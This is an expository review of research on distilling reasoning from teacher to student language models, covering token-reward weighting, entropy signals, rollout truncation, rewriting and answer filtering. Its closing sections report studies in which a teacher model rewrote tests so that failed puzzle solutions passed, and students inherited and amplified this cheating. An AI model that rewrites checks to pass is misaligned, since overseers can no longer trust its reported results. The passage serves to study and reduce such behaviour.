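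Yang and colleagues report that all eight of their configurations lowered accuracy, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But one of the eight used no teacher, and another imitated reference solutions. For the five main comparisons, the probability is 6%. The same software improved a weaker student's accuracy on easier problems, from 43.6% to 48.2% on GSM8K, so a programming fault is unlikely. That student differed in too many ways for the comparison to show that wrong prefixes caused the decline.

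Gui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart*, studied when a teacher's guidance fails. Their student had 4 billion parameters and their teacher had 30 billion. The student handled simulated customer service requests over many turns, each consisting of some reasoning and an action. Within a turn, the gap between the two models' log-probabilities narrowed from 0.62 to 0.37 per token after the opening, so the teacher's rewards distinguished less and less well between good and bad continuations. The gap showed no such trend from one turn to the next.

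In 267 failed tasks, the teacher's probabilities for the student's text stayed steady across turns until the student's first wrong action, then dropped and remained lower. The drop was modest, about 0.3 standard deviations, and occurred whether the mistake came early or late, so length alone may be a poor guide to where a rollout stops being useful. One reason the probabilities were steady before the mistake is that the software removed the student's reasoning from earlier turns, so the teacher never read much of the student's writing at once. In a long mathematics solution, the teacher has to read all of the student's earlier reasoning.

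Gui and colleagues treat the lower probabilities as a sign that the context is unfamiliar to the teacher, and use them to end rollouts early. But a teacher can also correctly assign a low probability to a bad action, and the study did not measure whether the teacher's later guidance was wrong. The same signal would also miss a repetition loop, because the teacher's probabilities stay high there.

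## Weighting token rewards by the teacher's reliability

If a teacher's token rewards are more reliable in some places than others, a developer can give each one a weight between 0 and 1 so that doubtful rewards count for less. *TRAC* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) combines three such weights and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage for a right answer.

They first examined how Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B behaved as teachers of Qwen3-8B-Base on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Both teachers failed on a noticeable share of the problems. Even the larger one sometimes gave wrong rollouts higher average token rewards than correct ones. Within a single correct rollout, the teacher was sure about most tokens but very unsure about a few. Each weight addresses one of these weaknesses.

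### The three weights

Two of the weights use entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens $v$:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

Entropy is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one next token. If it splits the probability equally among five tokens, entropy is log 5, or about 1.61.

The problem weight estimates whether the teacher can solve the problem. To save the compute needed for the teacher to solve every problem several times, Wu and colleagues have it read the reference solution once and average the teacher's entropy over all the tokens. An average of 0.1 or less gets full weight, an average of 1.0 or more gets none, and the weight falls linearly in between. The average tended to be lower on problems that the teacher solved more often. Using it preserved 97% of the performance they got by measuring the teacher's accuracy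 directly.

Entropy is still an indirect measure of the teacher's agreement with the reference solution, because it is also low when the teacher assigns high probability to a different next step. The probability the teacher assigns to the reference solution's tokens would measure agreement more directly.

Each rollout gets a weight of 1 or 0, depending on the average log-probability per token that the teacher gives it. A correct rollout keeps its token rewards only if its average is higher than the mean for the wrong rollouts on the same problem. A wrong rollout keeps them only if its average is lower than the mean for the correct ones. This should remove the token rewards from many repetitive wrong rollouts, since a teacher gives repeated text high probability. If the rollouts for a problem are all correct or all wrong, no comparison is possible and the weight defaults to 1.

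The token weight depends on the teacher's entropy at that position. It is 1 if the entropy is 0.2 or less, 0 if it is 1.5 or more, and again falls in a straight line in between. The advantage of token $t$ in rollout $i$ is then

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + w_{\text{problem}} \times w_{\text{rollout}} \times w_{\text{token}} \times r_t$$

where $A_i$ is the rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage and $r_t$ is the token reward. Because the weights multiply, a single 0 removes the teacher's influence and leaves plain GRPO.

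### One token through the formula

Take the word "half" in the student's "50 minutes is half an hour", which had a token reward of −3.40. Suppose the teacher's average entropy on the reference solution is 0.4. The problem weight is

$$\frac{1.0 - 0.4}{1.0 - 0.1} = 0.67$$

Suppose also that the teacher's average log-probability is −0.60 for this incorrect rollout and −0.35 for the two correct ones. The teacher correctly scores the incorrect rollout lower, so the rollout weight is 1.

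At the position of "half", the teacher gave "5/6" a probability of 0.93 and "half" 0.02. If it divided the remaining 0.05 evenly among five other tokens, its entropy was 0.376, and the token weight is

$$\frac{1.5 - 0.376}{1.5 - 0.2} = 0.86$$

The weighted reward for "half" is 0.67 × 1 × 0.86 × (−3.40) = −1.96. The rollout's GRPO advantage was −0.58, so "half" gets a total of −2.54, while tokens where the two models agree stay close to −0.58. In a correct rollout, "5/6" at the same position would get +1.73 from GRPO and +0.76 from the teacher. The answer check determines whether the whole rollout was good, and the teacher's reward concentrates the credit or blame on particular tokens.

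### Adding the teacher's reward after normalization

A more obvious design would add the teacher's rewards to the reward for a correct answer and then normalize the total across the group, but this can give a rollout a higher advantage only because the teacher was unreliable on it. Suppose two rollouts each earn 1 for a correct answer and have an average token reward of −0.20. If the rollout check sets the second rollout's token rewards to zero, the totals are 0.80 and 1.00, and the second gets the higher advantage.

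Wu and colleagues describe the opposite bias, in which the second rollout scores lower. But token rewards are negative on average, so losing some of them will more often raise a rollout's score. In either case, the student's update would depend partly on where the teacher was unreliable.

Normalizing the total would also inflate the token rewards when every rollout is wrong, because the rollouts' scores would then differ only through the teacher's small rewards. If the standard deviation of those scores were 0.05, dividing by it would multiply every token reward by 20.

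Because the teacher's token rewards are added after GRPO computes its advantages, a group of rollouts that are all wrong gets zero advantage from GRPO but still receives the usual token rewards. The student can therefore learn from problems it never solves, and Wu and colleagues report that fewer training problems remained completely unsolved than with GRPO. But the rollout check does not apply to these groups, so on the problems where the student most needs the teacher, only the two entropy weights protect it from the teacher's errors.

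### How much the weights helped

Wu and colleagues tested the parts separately with Qwen3-8B-Base as the student. In every row but the last, the teacher was Qwen3-8B, a fully post-trained model of the same size.

| Reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with answer keys only | 25.6% | 20.2% |
| Plus unweighted token rewards | 26.3% | 21.5% |
| Plus token rewards, problem weight only | 27.9% | 23.0% |
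| Plus token rewards, rollout weight only | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Plus token rewards, token weight only | 27.0% | 22.5% |
| Plus token rewards, all three weights | 29.5% | 24.0% |
| Same, added before normalization | 26.8% | 22.2% |
| All three weights, Qwen3-32B as teacher | 29.9% | 24.3% |

The unweighted rewards added 0.7 points on AIME 2024, and the weights added another 3.2. A teacher four times as large added only 0.4.

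With 30 problems and eight sampled answers to each, the rise from 25.6% to 29.5% is about nine more correct answers out of 240. The larger teacher's advantage is one correct answer. The ranking of the three individual weights could easily change in another run.

The evidence that the whole method beats GRPO is broader. In the main comparisons, across six students and six mathematics tests, it scored higher in all 36 cases, and the students' averages rose by 2.0 to 7.4 points. But these comparisons don't separate the effect of the weights from that of having a teacher at all. The method added only 25 seconds to a training step of 185 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter student.

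In one table, Qwen3-1.7B scores 27.1% on AIME 2025 with plain GRPO and 23.0% with TRAC, which contradicts both the pattern and the accompanying text's claim that TRAC is superior across benchmarks. The GRPO figure may be a copying error, because it matches TRAC's score on AIME 2024 in the same table. If the figure is correct, the teacher's rewards made this student worse on AIME 2025.

A more basic limitation is that the method needs labeled problems. The problem weight requires a written reference solution, and both the rollout weight and the GRPO advantage require knowing which rollouts are right. With unlabeled problems, only the token weight would remain, and no experiment tested it without an answer key. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) proposes a more direct version of the problem weight, in which the teacher solves each problem several times and its answers are checked to decide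 whether to trust it on that problem, but this check also requires labels.

### Whether low entropy means that a teacher is right

The teacher's entropy measures how uncertain its prediction of the next token is, given the text so far. Entropy can be low even when that text contains a mistake or a repetition loop, because the continuation may still be easy to predict, as "an" was after "50 minutes is half".

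High entropy can be just as misleading, because it may only mean that there are several good continuations. Suppose the teacher splits nearly all its probability equally among five good continuations of "50 minutes is" and gives "half" almost none. Its entropy is about 1.61, above the upper threshold of 1.5, so the token weight is 0 and the justified penalty for "half" is lost.

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) argues that these uncertain positions are worth learning from because they often contain several plausible lines of reasoning. After ordinary distillation, only 6.8% of the student's tokens had an entropy of at least 1, compared with 18.5% of the teacher's. The paper's method adds the forward KL divergence at uncertain positions so that the student learns the teacher's full range of options, whereas TRAC reduces the teacher's influence there.

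*When and Where to Trust the Teacher* (2026) found that, in 2,400 solutions from a 1.7-billion-parameter student, most of the large disagreements with its 4-billion-parameter teacher occurred where the teacher's entropy was high. Giving less weight to high-entropy tokens therefore shrinks many of the teacher's largest corrections, whether they are useful or noise.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, tried to tell the two apart. They used self-distillation, so the teacher was the student itself, Qwen3-4B, with the right answer added to its prompt, rather than a stronger model. They took correct rollouts, found positions where the teacher was uncertain, and replaced the student's token with one the teacher preferred. The student then finished the solution without seeing the answer. If it usually failed, they counted the teacher's suggestions at that position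 as unreliable.

Of 279 uncertain positions, 271 were harmless and 8 were unreliable. Entropy hardly separated the two groups. In pairs with one position of each kind, various measures of uncertainty identified the unreliable one 51 to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing the earlier position identified it 83% of the time, but with only eight unreliable positions, the true figure could be anywhere from 66 to 95%.

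All 279 positions in the test had high entropy, so it cannot show whether confident positions are more reliable than uncertain ones, which matters for TRAC. Nearly all the uncertain positions were harmless, so uncertainty is a poor reason to distrust a teacher on a correct rollout. Entropy seems more informative when averaged over a whole reference solution, as Wu and colleagues found, perhaps because that text is known to be right and individual fluctuations cancel out.

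### Early tokens or late ones

Liu and colleagues concluded that later tokens should count for more. If $x$ is how far through the rollout a token comes, from 0 to 1, its weight is

$$w = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{-(x-0.30)/0.10}}$$

A token 5% of the way through a response gets a weight of 0.31, and one 60% of the way through gets 0.96. Compared with equal weights, this weighting raised the average score on four mathematics tests by 0.35 to 0.50 points for three student models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. A single model's scores on one competition often varied by more than that across repeated evaluations.

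The effect of a token's position may have little to do with the teacher. Late in a correct rollout, most of the solution is already written, so changing one token rarely makes it wrong. In a failed rollout, later tokens follow more of the student's mistakes, and the teacher may be less useful there.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, cut the student's rollouts off at different points and had the teacher finish them. They measured teacher completion accuracy, the share of these completions that reached the right answer. As the prefixes grew longer, accuracy fell markedly if they came from wrong rollouts, but stayed level or rose if they came from right ones. The teacher was the student model itself with a full reference solution in its prompt, so a bad prefix could lead it to a wrong answer even when it had the solution.

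A separate, stronger teacher has the same difficulty. According to *O$^2$PD* (2026), Qwen3-4B solved 85.8% of MATH-500 alone and Qwen3-1.7B solved 73.8%, but Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell as it continued from longer prefixes written by Qwen3-1.7B.

Part of the decline follows from how such tests work. When the prefix is a complete wrong solution, the teacher has almost no room to correct it, so completion accuracy must be near zero, just as it must be near 100% when the prefix is a complete right solution. The useful information is how early the decline begins, since that indicates how much of a failed rollout is worth training on.

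Wang and colleagues train on all of each correct rollout but only on the first 100 tokens of each incorrect one. They found this cutoff by averaging the teacher's entropy from the start of a rollout up to each position. The averages for correct and incorrect rollouts were almost the same at first, but after about 100 tokens the average for incorrect rollouts stayed higher. These averages show where incorrect rollouts start to differ as a group, but they don't assess individual tokens.

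They also use forward KL divergence for right rollouts and reverse KL for wrong ones. If $\rho$ is the teacher's probability for a token divided by the student's, forward KL has the same effect as giving the token an advantage of $\rho - 1$, while reverse KL gives it $\log \rho$. These advantages are −0.97 and −3.40 for "half", and +2.72 and +1.31 for "5/6". Right rollouts therefore get larger rewards for tokens the teacher finds more likely than the student does, and wrong rollouts get larger penalties for tokens it finds less likely.

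The researchers compared the methods on three competitions, again with each student acting as its own teacher:

| Training method | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 61.1% | 61.7% |
| All tokens weighted equally | 42.3% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| Every rollout cut short | 38.2% | 61.4% | 63.7% |
| More weight on later tokens | 43.3% | 63.1% | 65.4% |
| Only wrong rollouts cut short | 44.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

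Position weighting helped somewhat more here than in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Cutting only the wrong rollouts worked best, but it requires an answer check to identify them. The training that improved mathematics also lowered the 4-billion-parameter student's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The score fell from 60.3% to 54.1% when only wrong rollouts were cut, to 49.2% with equal weights and to 46.2% with position weighting.

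### Rewriting failed rollouts

Weighting can reduce the effect of a bad stretch of a rollout, but it can't show the student what it should have written instead. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* that this limits every method that only adjusts token rewards, however good the teacher is.

Suppose the student has written "50 minutes is half an hour". A good teacher would continue with "Wait" and then correct the fraction, but the student continues with "so she earned", and the teacher has to score that continuation. If training compares the models' full probabilities, the teacher may give "Wait" a high probability at one token after another, but training never includes its probabilities for the words that would follow "Wait". The student may therefore learn to write "Wait" without learning how to fix the mistake. The ordinary token reward scores only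 the tokens the student wrote, so "Wait" gets no score.

*Correcting or Continuing?* proposes giving the teacher the problem and the student's complete rollout and asking for a corrected version. The student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities along the corrected text. Starting from the student's own attempt should keep the correction close to what the student could have written. This closeness seems to matter as well as correctness. In the paper's experiments, training the student directly on reference solutions lowered its accuracy, and further on-policy distillation only brought it back to where it had started.

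With Qwen3-8B as a separate teacher, rewriting raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average over five mathematics tests from 33.3% to 37.9%. Ordinary on-policy distillation reached 35.8% and GRPO 37.1%. The gain over ordinary distillation was larger when the student had many attempts per problem. On AMOBench, a set of very hard competition problems, the student solved 53.8% of the problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 46.7% after ordinary distillation. The main drawback is that the teacher has to write a second solution for every rollout, which takes much more computation than scoring the rollout.

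### Handing over to the teacher

In *Pass the Baton* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher can take over while the student is still writing. It does so when its most likely next token is a word such as "Wait", "But" or "However" and no such word is among the student's five most likely tokens. The teacher writes that word and three short paragraphs, about 23 tokens each, and then the student continues. The rollout ends after a second takeover. The usual token reward applies to the whole text, and the method needs no answer key.

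In one example, a shopper must spend exactly 50 ringgit on as many fruits as possible, buying at least one each of apples at 3 ringgit, mangoes at 4 and papayas at 5. The student tried 15 apples, which left 5 ringgit, and concluded that it could still afford a mango and a papaya. At that point, the student gave "So" a probability of 51%, while the teacher gave "But" 74%. The teacher took over and wrote that the two fruits would cost 9 ringgit. The student then found a valid purchase of 12 apples, one mango and two papayas, which gives the correct total of 15 fruits.

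The teacher's corrections help most when they come early in a rollout. On 128 problems, before any training, the student's rollouts reached the right answer 27.7% of the time. Letting the teacher write only the single word at each signal raised this to 35.0%, although the teacher contributed 0.35% of the tokens. Letting it write more at each signal raised accuracy to 42.0%. When the researchers skipped the first few signals and had the teacher step in later, accuracy fell to 34.0% and then 29.5%.

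### The remedies with a stronger teacher

Xu and colleagues also compared several remedies using a teacher that really was stronger, a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 61.3% on eight mathematics tests:

| Training method | 0.6B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| GRPO with answer keys | 24.7% | 34.4% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 28.0% | 41.2% |
| First 4,096 tokens of each rollout only | 30.4% | 45.5% |
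| Rewriting | 18.1% | 30.7% |
| Handing over to the teacher | 31.0% | 47.0% |

Handing over performed best, but simply cutting rollouts short gave most of the same gain over ordinary distillation. For the larger student, the cutoff accounts for 4.2 of the 5.7 points. Even a limit of 1,024 tokens beat training on full rollouts (43.4% against 41.2%). One reason may be that training on the early part of a rollout also affects the later part. In *O$^2$PD*, applying the loss only to the first 20% of each rollout made the two models agree more on the rest.

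Cutting every rollout short did not help in Wang and colleagues' comparison, probably because their rollouts were already limited to 1,024 tokens. Rollouts in Xu and colleagues' experiments could reach 16,384 tokens, so there was far more unhelpful text to remove.

The remaining 1.5-point lead from handing over to the teacher depends on the rule's settings. The rule checks for words like "Wait" among the student's five most likely tokens. The student scored 44.3% when the rule checked only the most likely token and 43.1% when it checked the top ten, both below its score with the simple cutoff. The teacher's text still seems to help. The student scored 43.5% when the rollout ended at the first signal, and 46.3% when the teacher wrote its correction before the rollout ended.

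Rewriting did far worse in the study by Xu and colleagues than in the one by Jiang and colleagues. Nearly 19% of the rewritten solutions contained traces of the rewriting task, such as references to "the original solution", so the student was learning to discuss a draft that did not exist. Xu and colleagues also describe preparing the rewrites offline, while Jiang and colleagues rewrote fresh rollouts from the current student. The two studies also used different models. The method may therefore work well only with a suitable teacher and careful implementation.

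*What Shared Prefixes Hide* (2026) reports that hiding random parts of the earlier reasoning from the student during updates improves both rewriting and fixed cutoffs. When the teacher and student read the same prefix, they may confidently predict the same next token, which leaves the student little to learn. Hiding parts of the prefix makes the student rely less on it.

A developer can also prepare the teacher for the student's mistakes. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train the teacher to correctly finish solutions the student has started, then distilling from it in the usual way. Unlike handing over, this extra training needs problems with known answers.

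## Learning from solutions the teacher writes

A teacher can also write complete solutions for the student to imitate, a method usually called supervised distillation. The teacher solves a set of problems, a filter discards some of its solutions, and training makes the student more likely to write the ones that remain. For a solution $y$ to a problem $x$, the training loss is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

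where $y_{<t}$ is the teacher's text before token $t$. In the babysitting example, the student gave "5/6" a probability of 0.25 after "50 minutes is", so that token adds 1.39 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.90 cuts this to 0.11.

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* that the main advantage of imitation over reinforcement learning is that its loss contains information about the correct solution even when the student never solves the problem. But the student also copies whatever else the solutions contain.

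### How a student can become more reliable than its teacher

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained students with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to solve problems by translating them into a formal language and running Z3, a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. The teacher, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, usually made three attempts at each training problem without seeing the answer. A filter kept an attempt only if the final answer was right and Z3 had run a nontrivial check that used the problem's content. About 75% of 14,307 attempts passed.

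If $Z$ is the chance that one attempt passes the filter, the chance of getting at least one usable solution from $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - Z)^K$$

With a $Z$ of 0.3, three attempts yield at least one usable solution 66% of the time, and eight attempts do so 94% of the time. The student trains only on the successes. If it copied them perfectly, it would always solve a problem that its teacher solves 30% of the time.

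The clearest example is AR-LSAT, a set of logic puzzles from law school admission tests. The teacher got all three attempts right on 48.4% of the problems. The students had to get four out of four:

| Student | All four right, before training | All four right, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 3.5% | 56.0% |
| 9B | 23.5% | 64.0% |
| 27B | 78.5% | 92.0% |

The comparison is not exact, because the teacher's figure comes from the training problems and the students' figures come from new ones. The largest student was also more reliable than the teacher before this training, so only the two smaller students overtook the teacher. All three also had a second stage of training, which taught them to prefer accepted attempts to rejected or weakly supported ones, but most of the improvement came from imitation. Across 37 tests, imitation raised the smallest student's four-out-of-four rate from 64.1%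 to 89.2%, and the second stage added 2.5 points. For the largest student, imitation alone lowered the rate slightly, from 97.7% to 97.1%.

If $Z$ is zero, more attempts don't help. On 27% of the AR-LSAT training problems, the teacher found no right answer in three attempts. A student can still solve such problems if it learns the necessary methods from other problems. Ganguly and colleagues report that their student did this with reusable ways of encoding a puzzle. But the student gets no examples of methods that the teacher never uses successfully. Filtering also gives easy problems a larger share of the data. Unless the developer caps the number of solutions per problem, a problem with a $Z$ of 0.9 supplies nine times as many as one with a $Z$ of 0.1.

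A filter that checks only final answers also passes some bad reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is often right. Stricter filters have not helped much. When Ganguly and colleagues dropped the requirement that the formal statements be substantial and use the problem's content, the smallest student's reliability on five hard tests barely changed (40.3% against 40.9%). In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), students trained only on solutions whose reasoning people had judged valid did 5 to 11% worse than students trained on all solutions with right answers. The paper attributes this to a trade-off between the quality and number of examples.

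### Whether wrong solutions do harm

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, tested this by training students on all of a teacher's solutions, only the correct ones or only the wrong ones. The teachers were smaller than the students, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

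| Student | Teacher | No training | All solutions | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.5B | 30.7% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| 14B | 7B | 35.9% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| 32B | 14B | 38.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

Students trained only on wrong solutions still gained 13 to 17 points. Those trained only on correct solutions did best each time, scoring 1 to 5 points higher than those trained on the unfiltered set. But the comparison does not isolate correctness, because the sets differ in size and each teacher wrote one solution per problem, so the wrong solutions come from harder problems.

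Wrong solutions from a weak enough teacher can make the student worse. Training on unfiltered solutions from a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, which solved only 32% of MATH-500, lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score on that test from 60.2% to 52.0%. Training on the same teacher's filtered solutions raised the score from 60.2% to 69.2%, so filtering improved the result by 17 points. The gain from filtering was 8 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, which solved 59%, and 0.2 points for the largest student, whose teacher solved 81%.

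This trend may explain why no method of filtering answers gave a significant improvement in *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a set of solutions for imitation, mostly with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student. The filters included a model judge and agreement among the teacher's answers. Every training set had 31,600 examples, so filtering did not reduce the amount of data. When the teacher is usually right, a filter has little to remove. For problems that the teacher mostly gets wrong, the experiment with the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher is probably the better guide.

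### The form of the reasoning and its content

A wrong solution can still show the student how to lay out a problem, work in steps, check a result and present an answer. These habits recur in thousands of examples, while a particular mistake may occur in only one. This would explain why students can learn from wrong solutions without picking up most of the mistakes.

Yuan and colleagues provide some support for this. A 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter student to 71.2% on MATH-500. A 32-billion-parameter teacher without that training raised the student only to 67.2%, although this teacher scored higher than the smaller one on at least one of the other tests. Some of the gain has even less to do with reasoning, because the student must often have failed to give a usable answer before training. It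 scored 14% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%.

Cetin and colleagues cite Dacheng Li and colleagues, who argue that the structure of a written solution may matter more than its correctness. But an experiment by Cetin and colleagues suggests that content matters too. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A student that had imitated solutions only to other kinds of problems solved 49.2% of the puzzles. Reinforcement learning on Countdown itself reached only 50.8%, so general habits of reasoning could apparently provide most of the same benefit. But students that imitated worked explanations of Countdown puzzles did better than either.

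A student may still learn false content. A mistake that the teacher repeats across many solutions is as regular as a good habit, so the student should learn it just as well by imitation.

### Why a stronger teacher may teach worse

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teachers write solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five students on each set. They repeated the whole procedure three times, which makes these results steadier than most in this field. Seven of the teachers and three of the students show the pattern, with scores averaged over four mathematics tests:

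| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B student | Qwen2.5-7B student | Qwen2.5-3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3% | 77.2% | 50.0% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1% | 77.1% | 47.3% | 29.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3% | 66.7% | 40.7% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3% | 76.8% | 51.8% | 33.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2% | 77.4% | 52.0% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5% | 74.6% | 52.0% | 34.2% |
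| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7% | 54.1% | 35.2% | 18.2% |

Across all 11 teachers, the rank correlation between the teacher's score and the student's is 0.49 for the largest student and about zero for the two smaller ones in the table. A teacher's test scores are therefore almost no help in predicting how much a small student will learn from it. Guha and colleagues likewise found QwQ-32B a better teacher than the higher-scoring DeepSeek-R1. The strongest teacher also failed in one experiment with token rewards.

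Yang and colleagues suggest that good examples are unlikely to come from the student but still close to what it might write. They measure this with the rank-surprisal ratio:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_t \text{rank}(y_t)}{\sum_t -\log p_{\text{student}}(y_t)}$$

A token's rank is its place among the student's options, with 1 for the most likely. In the babysitting example, "5/6" ranked second after "half" and had a probability of 0.25, so its ratio is 2/1.39, or 1.4. A token ranked 50th with a probability of 0.001 has a ratio of 7.2. Text that the student would have written anyway also scores badly. If every token ranks first with a probability of 0.95, the ratio is 19.5. A low ratio identifies text whose tokens the student ranks high but gives fairly low probabilities. The correlation between this measure and training results averaged 0.86 across the five students. That figure is based on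 11 teachers per student, all writing mathematics, but computing the measure requires no training run or answer key.

A different kind of test supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave parts of 12 models' correct solutions to two much weaker models, which had to finish them without being trained on them. More accurate models' partial solutions tended to help less (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 and came 11th in helpfulness, which fits its poor record as a teacher above. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy, was the most helpful, so strong models can write solutions that weak ones can follow.

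Even teachers weaker than the student can produce large gains. With correct solutions from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, the 7-billion-parameter student of Yuan and colleagues rose from 60.2% to 79.0% on MATH-500, against 80.2% after GRPO with an answer key. The paper describes this as recovering 94% of the gains of reinforcement learning:

$$\frac{79.0 - 59.0}{80.2 - 59.0} = 0.94$$

The 59.0 is the teacher's score, not the student's score before training. This makes no difference here because the two were almost equal, but it can be misleading in other cases. By the same formula, the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher's unfiltered solutions recovered 41% of the gains, even though training on them made the student worse than before.

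The 94% is also the best case, and it comes from a test that this student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, may have partly memorized. With the same teacher, a 14-billion-parameter student improved on its starting score by 75% as much as it did with reinforcement learning. The teacher had learned from reinforcement learning with an answer key, so the method still needs that step, but on a smaller and cheaper model.

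### Teachers trained to explain known answers

If solving problems and teaching are different skills, a developer can train a model specifically to teach. Cetin and colleagues give a 7-billion-parameter teacher both the problem and its correct solution, and ask only for an explanation that connects them. Unlike filtered data, these explanations aren't limited to problems the teacher can solve.

The teacher's reward has two parts. The first is the log-probability that a student model gives to the correct solution after reading the explanation. Alone, this would favor an explanation that just repeats the answer, so the second part penalizes text that makes sense only to a reader who already knows the solution. The penalty is the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities for the explanation, given the solution, and the student's, given only the problem. For the babysitting problem, opening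 with "the answer is $10" would make the solution very likely but incur a large penalty. "50 minutes is 5/6 of an hour" would help the student reach $10 and would be a plausible next step even for a student who doesn't know the answer.

To check the reward, the researchers wrote 16 explanations of each problem, sorted them by reward into 16 training sets and trained a student on each. The ranking of the sets closely matched the students' results, with a correlation of more than 0.89.

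They then compared the trained teacher's explanations with DeepSeek-R1 solutions that another model had tidied up. The figures are averages over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA:

| Student | Examples | No training | DeepSeek-R1 solutions | Trained teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 17,000 | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32B | 17,000 | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |
| 32B | 1,000 | 53.2% | 65.6% | 71.4% |

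With the full set of examples, the 7-billion-parameter teacher's advantage on AIME 2024 was a single problem for each student, so it is safer to say that it matched a teacher nearly a hundred times its size. Its advantage was larger over a teacher of the same size trained to solve problems. After reinforcement learning, a student first trained on the 7-billion-parameter teacher's explanations scored 50.5%, while one first trained on the other teacher's raw solutions scored 38.6%, slightly below where it began.

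The method depends entirely on the solutions being right. If the answer key listed $6 when the correct answer was $10, a teacher rewarded for making the listed answer look likely would write a persuasive argument for $6 and earn the same reward. No experiment has measured how much harm this does.

### Cheating that students inherit

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) show in *Countdown-Code* how a teacher can pass on a repeated fault. They turned the Countdown puzzle into a programming task with two files, one for the solution and one for the test that checks it. A model can edit both, so it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test to accept anything. The researchers could always check separately whether the model had solved the puzzle.

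The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 solutions and occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. The filter kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 190, were cheats, which the filter could not catch because they were designed to pass the test.

Two of eight students learned to cheat when trained with reinforcement learning alone. When the other six first imitated the teacher's solutions and then had the same reinforcement learning, two of them also learned to cheat, by Gupta and Joshi's count. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80 to 90% of rollouts at their peak, while two smaller students stayed below 20% and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

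After imitation alone, the students almost never cheated, so evaluating them at that stage would have revealed nothing wrong. Reinforcement learning then amplified the remaining cheating, because a rare cheat gets a large advantage when the other rollouts in its group fail. The students also cheated the same way as the teacher. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always overwrote the test, whereas a student that discovered cheating by itself changed the target number.

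The resistance seen when 1.2% of the examples were cheats disappeared at higher percentages. When 5, 10 or 20% of 2,000 examples were cheats, Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time in each case. The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, a monitor model flagged 3% of Qwen2.5-7B's passing programs as cheats before this training and 38% afterwards.

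Removing the teacher's cheating solutions before the student imitated them kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the student solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy. The cheats were easy to remove because a program can check a Countdown answer exactly. When the only check is one the teacher has learned to fool, cheats pass the filter, and their share is largest on hard problems, where honest solutions are rare. For example, if a teacher solves a problem honestly in 4% of attempts and fools the check in 2%, a third of the solutions kept are cheats.

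*Right in the Right Way* (2026) tests a way to reduce cheating without identifying which solutions cheat. A second model learns to tell the student's solutions from the teacher's, and the student earns extra reward for solutions that look like the teacher's. Although the teacher cheated in 10% of its solutions, a 3-billion-parameter student rarely cheated, and it solved nearly as many puzzles as one trained with a perfect check. The researchers think that once the student cheats more often than the teacher, cheating marks a solution as the student's and lowers its reward. This can work only while most of the teacher's solutions are honest.
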